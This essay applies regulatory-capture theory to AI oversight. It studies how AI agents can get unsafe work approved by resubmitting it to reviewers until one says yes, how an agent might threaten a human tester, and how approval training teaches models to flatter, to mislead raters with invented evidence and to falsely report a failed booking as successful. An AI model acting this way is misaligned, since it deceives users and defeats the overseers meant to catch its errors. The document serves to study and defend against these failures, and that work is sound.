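Whether five overseers are better than one depends on how many have to agree. The table continues the earlier example, with the added assumption that each overseer wrongly rejects 10 percent of safe products.

| Rule for approval | Unsafe products approved | Safe products rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five is enough | 41% | 0.001% |
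| Three of five must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |

If there are five overseers, letting any one of them approve a product is dangerous. Requiring all five to approve it is very safe but blocks a lot of good products. A majority rule approves fewer bad products than a single overseer would and also blocks fewer good ones.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the overseers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose instead that 5 percent of unsafe products fool all five overseers, and that each overseer also makes independent mistakes that bring the share it wrongly approves to 10 percent. Requiring all five approvals then lets through 5 percent of unsafe products, not 0.001 percent. Shopping also becomes less useful, because the chance that at least one overseer approves an unsafe product falls from 41 to about 28 percent.

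A change in the approval rule can matter as much as a change in the overseers. Until July 2005, an influential bond index run by Lehman Brothers used the lower of a bond's ratings from Moody's and S&P, so a bond qualified as investment grade only if both agencies rated it that way. The index then switched to the middle of three ratings, adding Fitch's, so a bond needed only two of the three. If each agency independently had a 50 percent chance of rating a borderline bond investment grade, the switch would have raised the bond's chance of qualifying from 25 to 50 percent, even if Fitch was no more lenient than the others.

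Before alternating examinations began, federal and state regulators both oversaw each state-chartered bank in every period. Afterward, they took turns. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar ones whose supervision hadn't changed. The banks with alternating examiners received better ratings and held slightly less capital relative to their assets. The change reduced paperwork, as intended, but it also meant that the tougher regulator examined each bank half as often.

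Having several overseers can also make secret deals harder. In the earlier example of Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm with a stake of 8 could give a benefit of at most 4 to an agency that hid proof of the firm's low costs. If two agencies hold the proof and either can report it, the firm has to silence both, and can offer them only 2 each on average. Two agencies are also more likely to find the proof. If each independently finds it two times in three, at least one will find it eight times in nine. In 1999 Laffont and the economist David Martimort argued that separating regulators can protect against capture. The protection disappears if the firm can choose which agency investigates, because then it has to satisfy only one.

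Supporters of competition among bank regulators argue that a bank should be able to escape an unreasonable regulator, and that competition gets rid of unnecessary rules. Choice does protect firms from bad regulators, but it also lets them avoid good ones. Allowing firms to appeal to a panel they didn't choose would provide some of the same protection with less risk of that.

### Private regulators for AI companies

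Several proposals would have AI companies answer to government-licensed private overseers. Under one, called a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and requires every AI company to hire a licensed private regulator, which works out how to meet the targets. The regulators compete, which might encourage them to invent better tests than a government agency would.

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modeled such a market to find out how the government should pay the regulators. An obvious method, a bounty for every unsafe company a regulator catches, can fail because companies can see how careful a regulator is and behave accordingly. Suppose careful work costs a regulator 1 per company and the bounty is 2. If careful regulators frighten companies into behaving safely, they catch nobody and lose 1 per company, while careless regulators break even. Regulators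 then stop being careful, so companies stop behaving safely.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator unless the government finds that it missed something it should have caught. With a payment of 2, a careful regulator earns 1. A careless one earns nothing if the government discovers all its failures, but 1.2 if it discovers only 40 percent of them. In this example, the government therefore needs to discover more than half of the failures, which it can't do without its own experts.

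In the model's central game, companies are matched with a regulator and then decide how safe to be. Because they don't choose the regulator, the model can't show much about regulator shopping. If they could choose, a careless regulator might earn more in total by attracting more companies, even if it earned less from each. In the example, if the government discovers 60 percent of failures, a careless regulator earns 0.8 per company and a careful one earns 1. But if the careless regulator attracts 15 companies and the careful one attracts 10, the careless one earns 12 in total and the careful one 10.

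In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that AI companies could opt in to oversight by a private body authorized by the government, and in return would get legal protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants several such bodies because nobody yet knows the best way to oversee AI, and he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. Even so, the legal protection makes certification more valuable to companies, which gives them more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

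In 2025, California legislators introduced SB 813, which proposed government-approved private oversight bodies, and AB 1405, which proposed a public register of AI auditors. A register makes it easier to trace auditors with bad records, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from hiring the most lenient auditor on the list.

In September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

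The value of an external auditor depends on who chooses it, who pays it and who can dismiss it. If the AI company does all three, its auditor has the same reasons to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had before the experiment. Companies could instead pay into a common fund, with an outside body assigning and dismissing the auditors. The same applies to the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to station inside their offices.

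The Gujarat system would be harder to apply to AI than to factory smoke. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms, whereas a few companies build the most powerful AI systems and few auditors are qualified to test them. A lottery among three candidates is still better than letting the company choose. Backchecks are a bigger problem because two competent AI auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a system is safe, while two engineers who measure the same chimney should get about the same number. If the auditors' pay depended on agreeing, each might learn to give the answer they expected from the other. Backchecks would work best for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a system will help with a particular dangerous request.

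### Choosing AI judges and resubmitting work

A developer that grades its system with AI judges can shop among them very cheaply. It might try three judges and publish the highest score, or keep one judge and try ten versions of its instructions. With ten unbiased scores and unrelated errors, the highest exceeds the true quality by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error on average. AI judges often make the same mistakes, which reduces this exaggeration. If three judges share three quarters of the variance in their errors, publishing the highest score adds an average of 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 with unrelated errors. But averaging the three scores then removes little of the error, because the judges share most of it.

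The developer might sincerely believe that the highest score came from the judge that assessed the answers best. To avoid fooling itself, it can choose the judge and the instructions before it sees any scores, and report every score it collects.

When an AI system is trained on judges' approval, the rule for combining their scores also affects what the system learns. If each answer receives the highest of three judges' scores, training rewards answers that fool even one judge. If each receives the lowest, an answer has to satisfy all three to score well, but some good answers will be marked down because one judge misunderstood them.

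An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, can shop for approval without anyone planning it. Suppose a company lets an agent change its software once a reviewer approves, and the agent treats a rejection like a failed download and tries again with the next reviewer. With five reviewers who each wrongly approve 10 percent of harmful changes, a harmful change has the same 41 percent chance of being approved as before. The agent doesn't have to know that any reviewer is lenient. If its training rewards finished tasks and it can choose the reviewer, it may also come to favor the ones who approve most often.

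Resubmitting the same work to the same AI judge can also succeed, because the judge may give a different verdict each time and normally has no memory of its earlier ones. A human reviewer would probably notice the repetition by the third attempt. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88 percent.

An agent should be able to fix a fault and ask again, so banning all resubmission would be a mistake. The company can attach every rejection to the work, so that the next reviewer sees the earlier objection and checks whether the agent has dealt with it. It can also assign reviewers at random and have someone else recheck a fifth of the approvals, as in Gujarat. If 50 of 1,000 approvals were wrong, carefully rechecking a random 200 would find about 10 of them. The company could then check whether those came mostly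 from one reviewer or from work that another reviewer had already rejected.

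## Which kinds of capture need a bargain

An AI agent that resubmits its work until some reviewer approves it hasn't made a deal with any of them. A factory owner who pays an inspector to ignore a leak has made one, and it works only under four conditions:

1. The overseer wants something that the regulated party can deliver.
2. Each side understands what the other is offering and what it expects in return.
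3. Each side believes the other will keep its promise, although no court would enforce it.
4. The principal doesn't see the bargain.

The deal fails if the inspector doesn't care about money, mistakes the envelope for a holiday gift, doubts that the second half of the payment will come, or has a boss who reads his messages. Someone who argues that AI systems can't strike such bargains therefore only has to show that one condition for a deal is missing, but has to show this for every setting in which people use the systems.

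### Keeping a promise that no court will enforce

In *Soft regulatory capture*, Pflüger (2020) criticizes classical models of capture, such as Tirole's, for assuming that both sides will keep their secret agreement. People who take bribes are sometimes cheated. In *Deterrence and Constrained Enforcement*, Lambsdorff (2010) mentions officials in India who were bribed with counterfeit money and officials in China who received fake antiques.

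Lambsdorff also analyzed a 2009 survey of 70,110 households in 66 countries, which asked people whether they had paid a bribe in the past year and how sure they were that a bribed official would deliver. Among those who felt certain the official would deliver, 28 percent had paid a bribe, compared with 13 percent of those who felt uncertain. Lambsdorff warns that the survey doesn't show which caused which, since people who often pay bribes may have learned that officials in their town keep their word.

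According to the lecture notes *Lecture on Contract Theory*, Tirole's *Collusion and the Theory of Organizations* (1992) distinguished research that assumes side contracts will be enforced from research that explains how they enforce themselves. The explanations include word of honor, revenge and reputation.

Repeated dealings help sustain a bargain because an official who cheats a firm today loses its future bribes. The German federal government rotates its staff partly for this reason. Abbink (2004), in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, had people play bribers and officials, either in fixed pairs or with a new partner each round. Changing partners significantly reduced both the size of the bribes and the number of bad decisions they caused. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had already committed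 to returning the favor. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them. Since these officials' promises were not in doubt, this suggests that long relationships do more than make promises believable.

A lawful business relationship can also support a corrupt deal. Lambsdorff and Teksoz (2002), in *Corrupt Relational Contracting*, argue that corrupt partners usually rely on a legal connection, such as a long-term business relationship or membership of the same party. A supplier that sells to a ministry every year already knows the officials and risks losing future sales if it cheats them.

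Partners in a corrupt deal can even give each other evidence of it. An official might prefer a bank transfer to cash because it gives the briber proof of the payment, and so a reason to trust him not to back out. Lambsdorff concludes that heavier penalties can make a corrupt deal more secure by making that proof more dangerous. He suggests that governments either punish bribery severely and detect it often, or punish it mildly and let officials who took money up front keep it. The second approach would discourage bribery because an official could keep the money and do nothing in return. The argument is clever, but it comes from a model, and a government would have trouble explaining the lenient policy to voters.

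Some people also return favors when they don't have to. Lambsdorff cites experiments in which many players in the official's role reciprocated a bribe at their own expense, and bribers who had been cheated paid to retaliate. A gift can therefore influence an official without any promise.

### Capture by threat

A group can also get its way by punishing officials who refuse. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a member of parliament who opposed the monopolists could expect abuse, personal insults and sometimes real danger. Economists' later theories of influence were mostly about votes, contributions and bribes.

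In *Capture by Threat*, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003) modeled a policymaker whom groups can harass. Without that threat, her wish for re-election would lead her to choose good policies in all circumstances. When the groups can harass her, she chooses good policies only in some circumstances, so an honest and able leader may still adopt bad ones. Dal Bó and Di Tella suggest that voters might sensibly ignore unflattering stories about a politician's private life, because this gives the groups less to threaten her with.

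Suppose an official values making an honest decision at 10. A group threatens her with a smear campaign that would cost her 30, and she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it would go ahead. Refusing then has an expected cost of

0.4 × 30 = 12,

so she gives in, although nobody has paid her anything. She would refuse if she put the chance below one in three.

A group can also combine threats with payments. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005), in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, show that an official yields if the payment is at least her cost of acting dishonestly minus the expected cost of being punished for refusing. In this example, the minimum payment is 10 − 12 = −2, so the group could extort up to 2 from her in return for leaving her alone. If she thought the chance of punishment was only 20 percent, the group would have to pay her at least 4.

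Threats can also lack credibility, because once the official has refused, the smear campaign costs the group money and gains it nothing from her. The 2005 paper explains why a group might go ahead anyway. Suppose the group deals with ten officials in turn, each of whom would need a payment of 3 to make up for a corrupt decision. By spending 1, it can inflict a loss of 1.3 on anyone who refuses. The officials think there is a 10 percent chance that the group is vindictive and always punishes refusal. In the model, even a group that isn't vindictive would be certain to punish any of the first six officials who refused, to keep the later ones afraid. Those six therefore settle for 1.7 each. The last official gets 2.87, because only a vindictive group would punish her.

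A threat costs a group little when it works, because the group carries it out only against people who refuse. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) shows that a group able to use both bribes and threats will use both. The title refers to the choice between silver and lead that Colombian drug cartels gave to judges. For example, suppose a bribe or a punishment of size x costs the group x²/2 to deliver. An official needs 10 to make up for a corrupt decision, and one official in five will refuse whatever happens.

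| Method | Bribe offered | Punishment threatened | Cost to the group per favor obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes only | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Bribes and threats | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Threats make it worthwhile to corrupt officials for favors worth as little as 10. The official ends up 8 worse off whether she accepts or refuses, so capable people have a reason to choose another career. This model may help explain why political favors often seem to sell for so little money.

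A threat can work even when it is public. In June 2002 the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign. Two months later it had killed two of them, and 222 had resigned. Newspapers covered the campaign, but the state could not protect the mayors. Regulators more often face lawsuits than violence. During Argentina's economic crisis in 2002, banks could easily sue their supervisors, and the central bank's president asked for legal immunity, partly because he was struggling to recruit directors. Congress refused, and he resigned. In the 2006 model, immunity reduces corruption where the courts are weak, but it also protects corrupt officials.

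Sometimes a firm doesn't need to threaten a regulator to influence its decisions. Dal Bó and colleagues cite Leaver's work on firms that can release information damaging to a regulator's career. She found that American states whose regulators served shorter terms, and so had more reason to worry about their next job, reviewed electricity companies' returns less often and had higher household prices. These states may also differ in other ways that affect reviews and prices. Still, a cautious regulator can anticipate a complaint without any message from the firm, because a firm that dislikes a decision will complain anyway.

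An AI company could credibly threaten an outside evaluator with a lawsuit or the loss of access, because it has lawyers and will still be operating next year. Its AI system has no lawyers and may not be in use by then, so the evaluator would have less reason to believe a threat from it.

### An AI system and a human overseer

An AI system seems poorly placed to strike a corrupt bargain with a human tester. It has no money or jobs to offer. It may not remember the tester after the conversation ends, and the company that runs it can retrain or retire it, so it could hardly promise her a favor in five years. The company can also keep a copy of everything the system writes to her, whereas a lobbyist's private conversations with officials usually go unrecorded.

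The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim that the system has nothing to give. An AI agent may control a budget delegated by the company or have information the tester would like, and it can do useful work. A system that drafts a tester's reports could save her hours a week. But that help is part of a bargain only if she would lose it by being strict. A tester who can use the same system on an ordinary subscription gains nothing by approving it. A delegated budget is closer to a cash payment, but the money belongs to the company, which can check where it went.

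The tester and the AI system can probably understand each other, since producing and responding to language is what these systems do best. But she would have trouble telling whether an apparent offer of a bribe was meant as one. She also has an unusually good reason to report it, because the company employs her to find this sort of behavior. A building inspector who reports a bribe, by contrast, loses the money and makes trouble for himself.

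The system's short memory matters less if it can deliver immediately. It could do the work first and leave the tester feeling that she owed it something, as the players in the bribery experiments did. It may not need a lasting identity either. In the 2005 model, officials believed the group's threats because they thought it might be the kind that always punishes. If training had given a system a fixed tendency to retaliate, a tester could believe its threat even though it wasn't trying to protect a reputation. She could also run copies of the system to see what they did, which nobody can do with a lobbyist. The company could use the same test to find the fault, which makes the system easier to police than a person in this respect.

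Keeping records doesn't guarantee that anybody reads them. If a company reads one conversation in 1,000, chosen at random, it will miss a single improper offer 99.9 percent of the time. But if the system made such an offer in 1,000 conversations, the company would have a 63 percent chance of reading at least one. Random checks would therefore detect a widespread habit of offering bargains fairly easily, but would probably miss rare ones.

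Threats are a more serious possibility than bribes because the system doesn't have to own anything to make them. It only needs to be able to do harm, and it may be able to if the company has given it access to the tester's files or messages. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a case of an AI agent pressuring a software maintainer. We can infer little from a single case about how often this happens or whether it would work on a trained tester. The official in the earlier example gave in because she faced a loss of 30 on her own. If the company promised to protect anyone who reported a threat, and this cut her possible loss to 15, her expected loss would be 6 and she would refuse.

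### An AI system and an AI judge

A bargain looks even less likely when the overseer is an AI judge. The judge has no salary, career or family, and usually no memory of earlier jobs, so it isn't obvious what anyone could offer it or threaten it with. The developer also controls how the judge and the model it evaluates can communicate, and can limit the judge to reading the answer and returning a score.

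One objection is that training can give a judge something like an interest in the result. If a developer scores the system and its judge together on how many tasks they complete, approving bad work raises both scores, and training will make such approvals more likely. But the reward comes from the developer, and neither model has offered the other anything. The remedy is to score the judge only on its accuracy.

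Two AI models can exchange offers as easily as a model and a person can, at least where the developer lets them talk freely. An AI judge that returns only a score can't negotiate, but text written by the system it evaluates can still change its verdict without making an offer. For example, fake references made AI judges prefer the answers that included them.

Memory may also matter less between two models than between two people. A supplier learns what an official will do by dealing with him for years. Two copies of the same model may behave so similarly that each can respond as the other would without any history between them. But if a model judging an answer approves it because it would have written the same one, it would have done so without a deal. This is the shared outlook described in the section on cultural capture, and a developer would not find it by searching the records for an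 agreement.

As for secrecy, the developer can read everything that passes between the two models, but there may be far too much for people to read. A third AI model could read it instead, but it might miss the same things as the judge, so people would still have to check a sample.

The argument that bargaining doesn't carry over to AI oversight is strong for AI judges that only return scores, but weaker for human overseers, particularly where a system controls money or has access to private information. It doesn't cover the many kinds of influence that don't require a bargain.

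### Sorting the mechanisms

The mechanisms of capture differ in what they require of the two sides. In the table, "payment" means anything of value that the overseer gets, and "mutual understanding" means that both sides know what the overseer is supposed to do in return. Understanding an argument well enough to be persuaded by it doesn't count as mutual understanding, because the listener owes nothing for hearing it.

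A few entries in the table are debatable. Capture through jobs requires an understanding, but it can be unspoken, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model. Soft capture involves no deal, but the table counts the regulator's saved effort as a payment.

| Mechanism | Payment | Credible promise or threat | Mutual understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and campaign money in return for favorable rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
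| Secret payment for a favorable finding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jobs as a reward for leniency | Yes | Yes | Yes, often unspoken |
| Continued access as a reward for lenient evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes, often unspoken |
| Threat of punishment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gifts that leave the overseer feeling obliged | Yes | No | No |
| Overseers relaxing their standards to keep customers | Yes, the usual fee | No | No |
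| Soft capture | Yes, saved effort | No | No |
| Fear of complaints from the regulated party | No | No | No |
| Hidden, slanted or excessive information | No | No | No |
| Persuasion | No | No | No |
| Shared identity, status or friendship | No | No | No |
| Choosing a lenient overseer or resubmitting work | No | No | No |
| A developer keeping the AI judges whose verdicts it likes | No | No | No |
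| Approval training that rewards convincing errors | No | No | No |

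## Whether an AI system without intentions can capture its overseers

An AI system that learns to write convincing errors can change its overseers' verdicts without offering them anything. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, the regulated party must knowingly divert its overseer from its job. If an AI system can't do anything knowingly, its influence isn't capture in their sense, however much harm it does.

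Lawyers have a similar problem, since many laws base liability on intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, say that current AI agents don't have intentions as humans do. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose letting courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without treating the system as a person. They cite experiments in which AI agents stuck to goals and developed strategies.

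A system's written reasoning may not settle the question either. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users and then let them reason in a hidden scratchpad. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but most was distorted toward justifying whatever training had rewarded.

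### Three replies

If we drop the requirement of intent, as the review of cultural capture does, we might call an AI judge captured just because its mistakes favor the system it judges. Suppose a judge is too easy on long answers, and a system was already writing long answers before anyone used that judge. The system benefits from the judge's bias but did nothing to cause it. Calling the judge captured would repeat the error Stigler's followers made when they inferred a rule's purpose from its effects. For example, Carpenter and Moss criticize two economists who found that safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms and called this "predation by regulation".

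Another reply is to assign the intent to the developer. This works if an AI company deliberately trains a system to charm outside evaluators, because the company is then using the system to influence them. It doesn't work if the developer wanted the opposite, as when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users even though its guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged flattery. Ayres and Balkin say that AI programs are not themselves the responsible actors, and recommend objective standards, which judge people by how they should have behaved and not by what they had in mind. Such standards could help a court decide who should pay for the harm, but they wouldn't help a company find out whether its own raters have been misled.

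The most useful reply is to replace intent with a causal test. A behavior passes if training strengthened it because it influenced the overseer's verdict. Moths, for example, came to look like bark without planning to, because birds overlooked the ones that did. The long answers would pass this test only if the judge's approval had made them longer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has proposed a "behavioral selection model" based on a similar principle, which predicts that AI systems will have whatever patterns of thought lead to behavior that gets those patterns selected.

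The causal test avoids Stigler's error because it requires evidence of how the behavior arose. A developer can get that evidence by changing the reward and training the system again. No one can run a comparable experiment on the history of the Interstate Commerce Commission.

However, the causal test can't distinguish between systems that behave alike for different reasons. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, warns that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes later, depending on what motivated it. One system may write persuasive explanations out of habit, while another does so to pass the check and would look for a different method if the check changed. The test would also miss persuasion that a system worked out for itself after training. Evidence of intent would still help predict what a system will do next, even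 if we don't need it to show that approval training has influenced the overseers' verdicts.

### How approval training produces sycophancy

The best-studied example is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how approval training can increase it. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of approval training.)

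Suppose a user states a false belief, and the system agrees with it in 30 percent of its answers and corrects it in the rest. When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they choose the agreeing one 60 percent of the time. The reward model learns to score agreement slightly higher. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers another, training changes the odds of agreement to

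odds after = odds before × (0.6/0.4)ᵏ,

where k measures how hard the training pushes the system toward high scores.

| Training pressure (k) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

A mild preference among raters therefore becomes a strong habit in the system, even though the calculation involves no plan. If the raters had preferred corrections 60 percent of the time, the same training at k = 5 would have cut agreement with false beliefs to 5 percent. The training could not strengthen such agreement in a system that never showed it.

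More generally, Shapira and colleagues show that gentle training makes a behavior more common if the behavior covaries positively with reward among the answers the system already gives. Under strong pressure, a few answers with extremely high scores can matter more than the average. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a different bias, caused by shifts in the rater's state.

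Raters seem to have the preference this explanation depends on. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and examined existing data on human preferences. Shapira and colleagues report that the data showed people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often reward models favor agreement. For each question with a false belief attached, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the best-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. A developer who relied on these reward models would therefore be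 teaching sycophancy on a large minority of the questions.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. The model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the main reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check. The company believed that several changes, including a new signal from users' ratings, had together weakened the main signal's influence.

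The same kind of rating also helped the update pass its tests. OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users before release, and its measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter and then scores well in tests that use those ratings. None of the tests OpenAI required before release was specifically for sycophancy.

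This is strong evidence that approval training can produce influence the developer didn't want. It doesn't fully isolate the cause, because OpenAI withdrew the whole update instead of removing only the user ratings. The company called its explanation an early assessment and said several changes may each have contributed.

### Raters who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its errors harder for people to catch. In the study, 35 people judged a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. Training raised their approval of the models' work but barely improved the work itself. The table shows how often they approved incorrect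 work.

| Task | Before approval training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the reward model built for the task, evaluators' verdicts on the questions were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, up from 42.9 percent before. Each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been more accurate. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. One faulty program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote for it but only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests.

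Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded only for being correct. When these models were wrong, they misled evaluators much less often, which suggests that the approval reward had caused much of the effect.

But the experiment on questions had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the model usually saw only a small part of each passage during training. About 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some other changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 percent in the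 original setup.

Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They found that the text was cut less severely in the programming experiment, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems. They also accept that training on human feedback gives systems an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened with feedback from users.

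The figures from Wen and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary approval training misleads raters, but they may be informative about cases where the grader can't see enough to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

The experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that such influence can be hard to notice. In one, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model acted as a therapist. Even when only 2 percent of users would reward it for encouraging harmful habits, it learned to recognize those users and encourage their habits while giving the others proper advice, so an average over all users could hide the behavior. An AI model played all the users, so the experiments don't show how often real people would reward such behavior.

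### A test for a particular system

Suppose overseers judge 100 wrong answers. They approve 20 when they see only the work and 35 when they also see the system's explanation. The 15 extra approvals show that the explanation influences overseers, but not how the system came to write persuasively. It may have learned to do so from human text before any rater scored its output.

The developer therefore trains another version without the reward for approval. If this version's explanations add 5 wrong approvals instead of 15, the approval reward accounts for the difference of 10. The other 5 have some other cause, perhaps a general tendency to trust anything that comes with an explanation.

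This conclusion depends on the developer having a reliable answer key from people or tests that never relied on the system's explanations. Both versions should also start from the same model and get the same amount of training, with only the approval reward changed. Otherwise the extra training might explain part of the fall. If a version still rewarded for approval had also dropped from 15 to 12 after the extra training, only 7 points of the fall would be due to the change in reward.

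The two versions will also make different mistakes, so the developer should compare them on questions that both got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. The developer should assign overseers at random, show each overseer a given question only once and not reveal which version wrote the answer. Overseers should also judge correct answers. If explanations raise approval of correct answers from 60 to 90 percent, they may be worth keeping despite the extra errors.

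In practice, 100 independent judgments in each of the four groups would be too few. The margin of error on the 10-point figure would be about 17 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 judgments in each group, the margin would fall to about 5 points.

### Weak, strong and corrosive capture of a check

Carpenter and Moss measure the harm from capture against having no regulation. A check on an AI system should be compared with what people would do without the check.

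Suppose a system writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are faulty. Without an AI judge, the company's staff would test the programs themselves and miss 40 of the faulty ones. With one, they stop testing and rely on its verdicts.

| What the company relies on | Faults missed | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 40 | No judge to capture |
| A judge that the system hasn't influenced | 20 | No capture |
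| A judge that convincing errors sometimes fool | 30 | Weak capture |
| A judge that convincing errors often fool | 55 | Strong capture |
| The uninfluenced judge, but on only half the programs | 60 | Corrosive capture, if the system's influence led to the cut |

The company is still better off with the judge that misses 30 faults, although that judge has become less useful. The judge that misses 55 is worse than having no judge, even though it catches 45, because the staff see its approval and stop looking for faults.

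Safety tests can give false assurance in the same way. When Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety training to their experiments, the models did better on standard safety tests, but their harmful behavior barely decreased. OpenAI's user trials may also have been worse than no trials, at least for detecting sycophancy, because the company might have taken its expert testers' doubts more seriously without the favorable results. It noticed the problem within days of the release, so its later monitoring still worked.

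Corrosive capture would probably happen more slowly. A company that sees nearly every program pass may start checking only half of them, and later a tenth. This is sensible if the system has improved, but the record would look just as good if the system had only learned to make its errors more convincing. The company can tell the difference by continuing to test a small random sample thoroughly. If the judge's record suggests that 2 percent of programs are faulty, thorough tests of 200 should find about 4 faulty programs. If they find 20, the judge has been missing faults, and the company has reduced its checks because of a misleading record.
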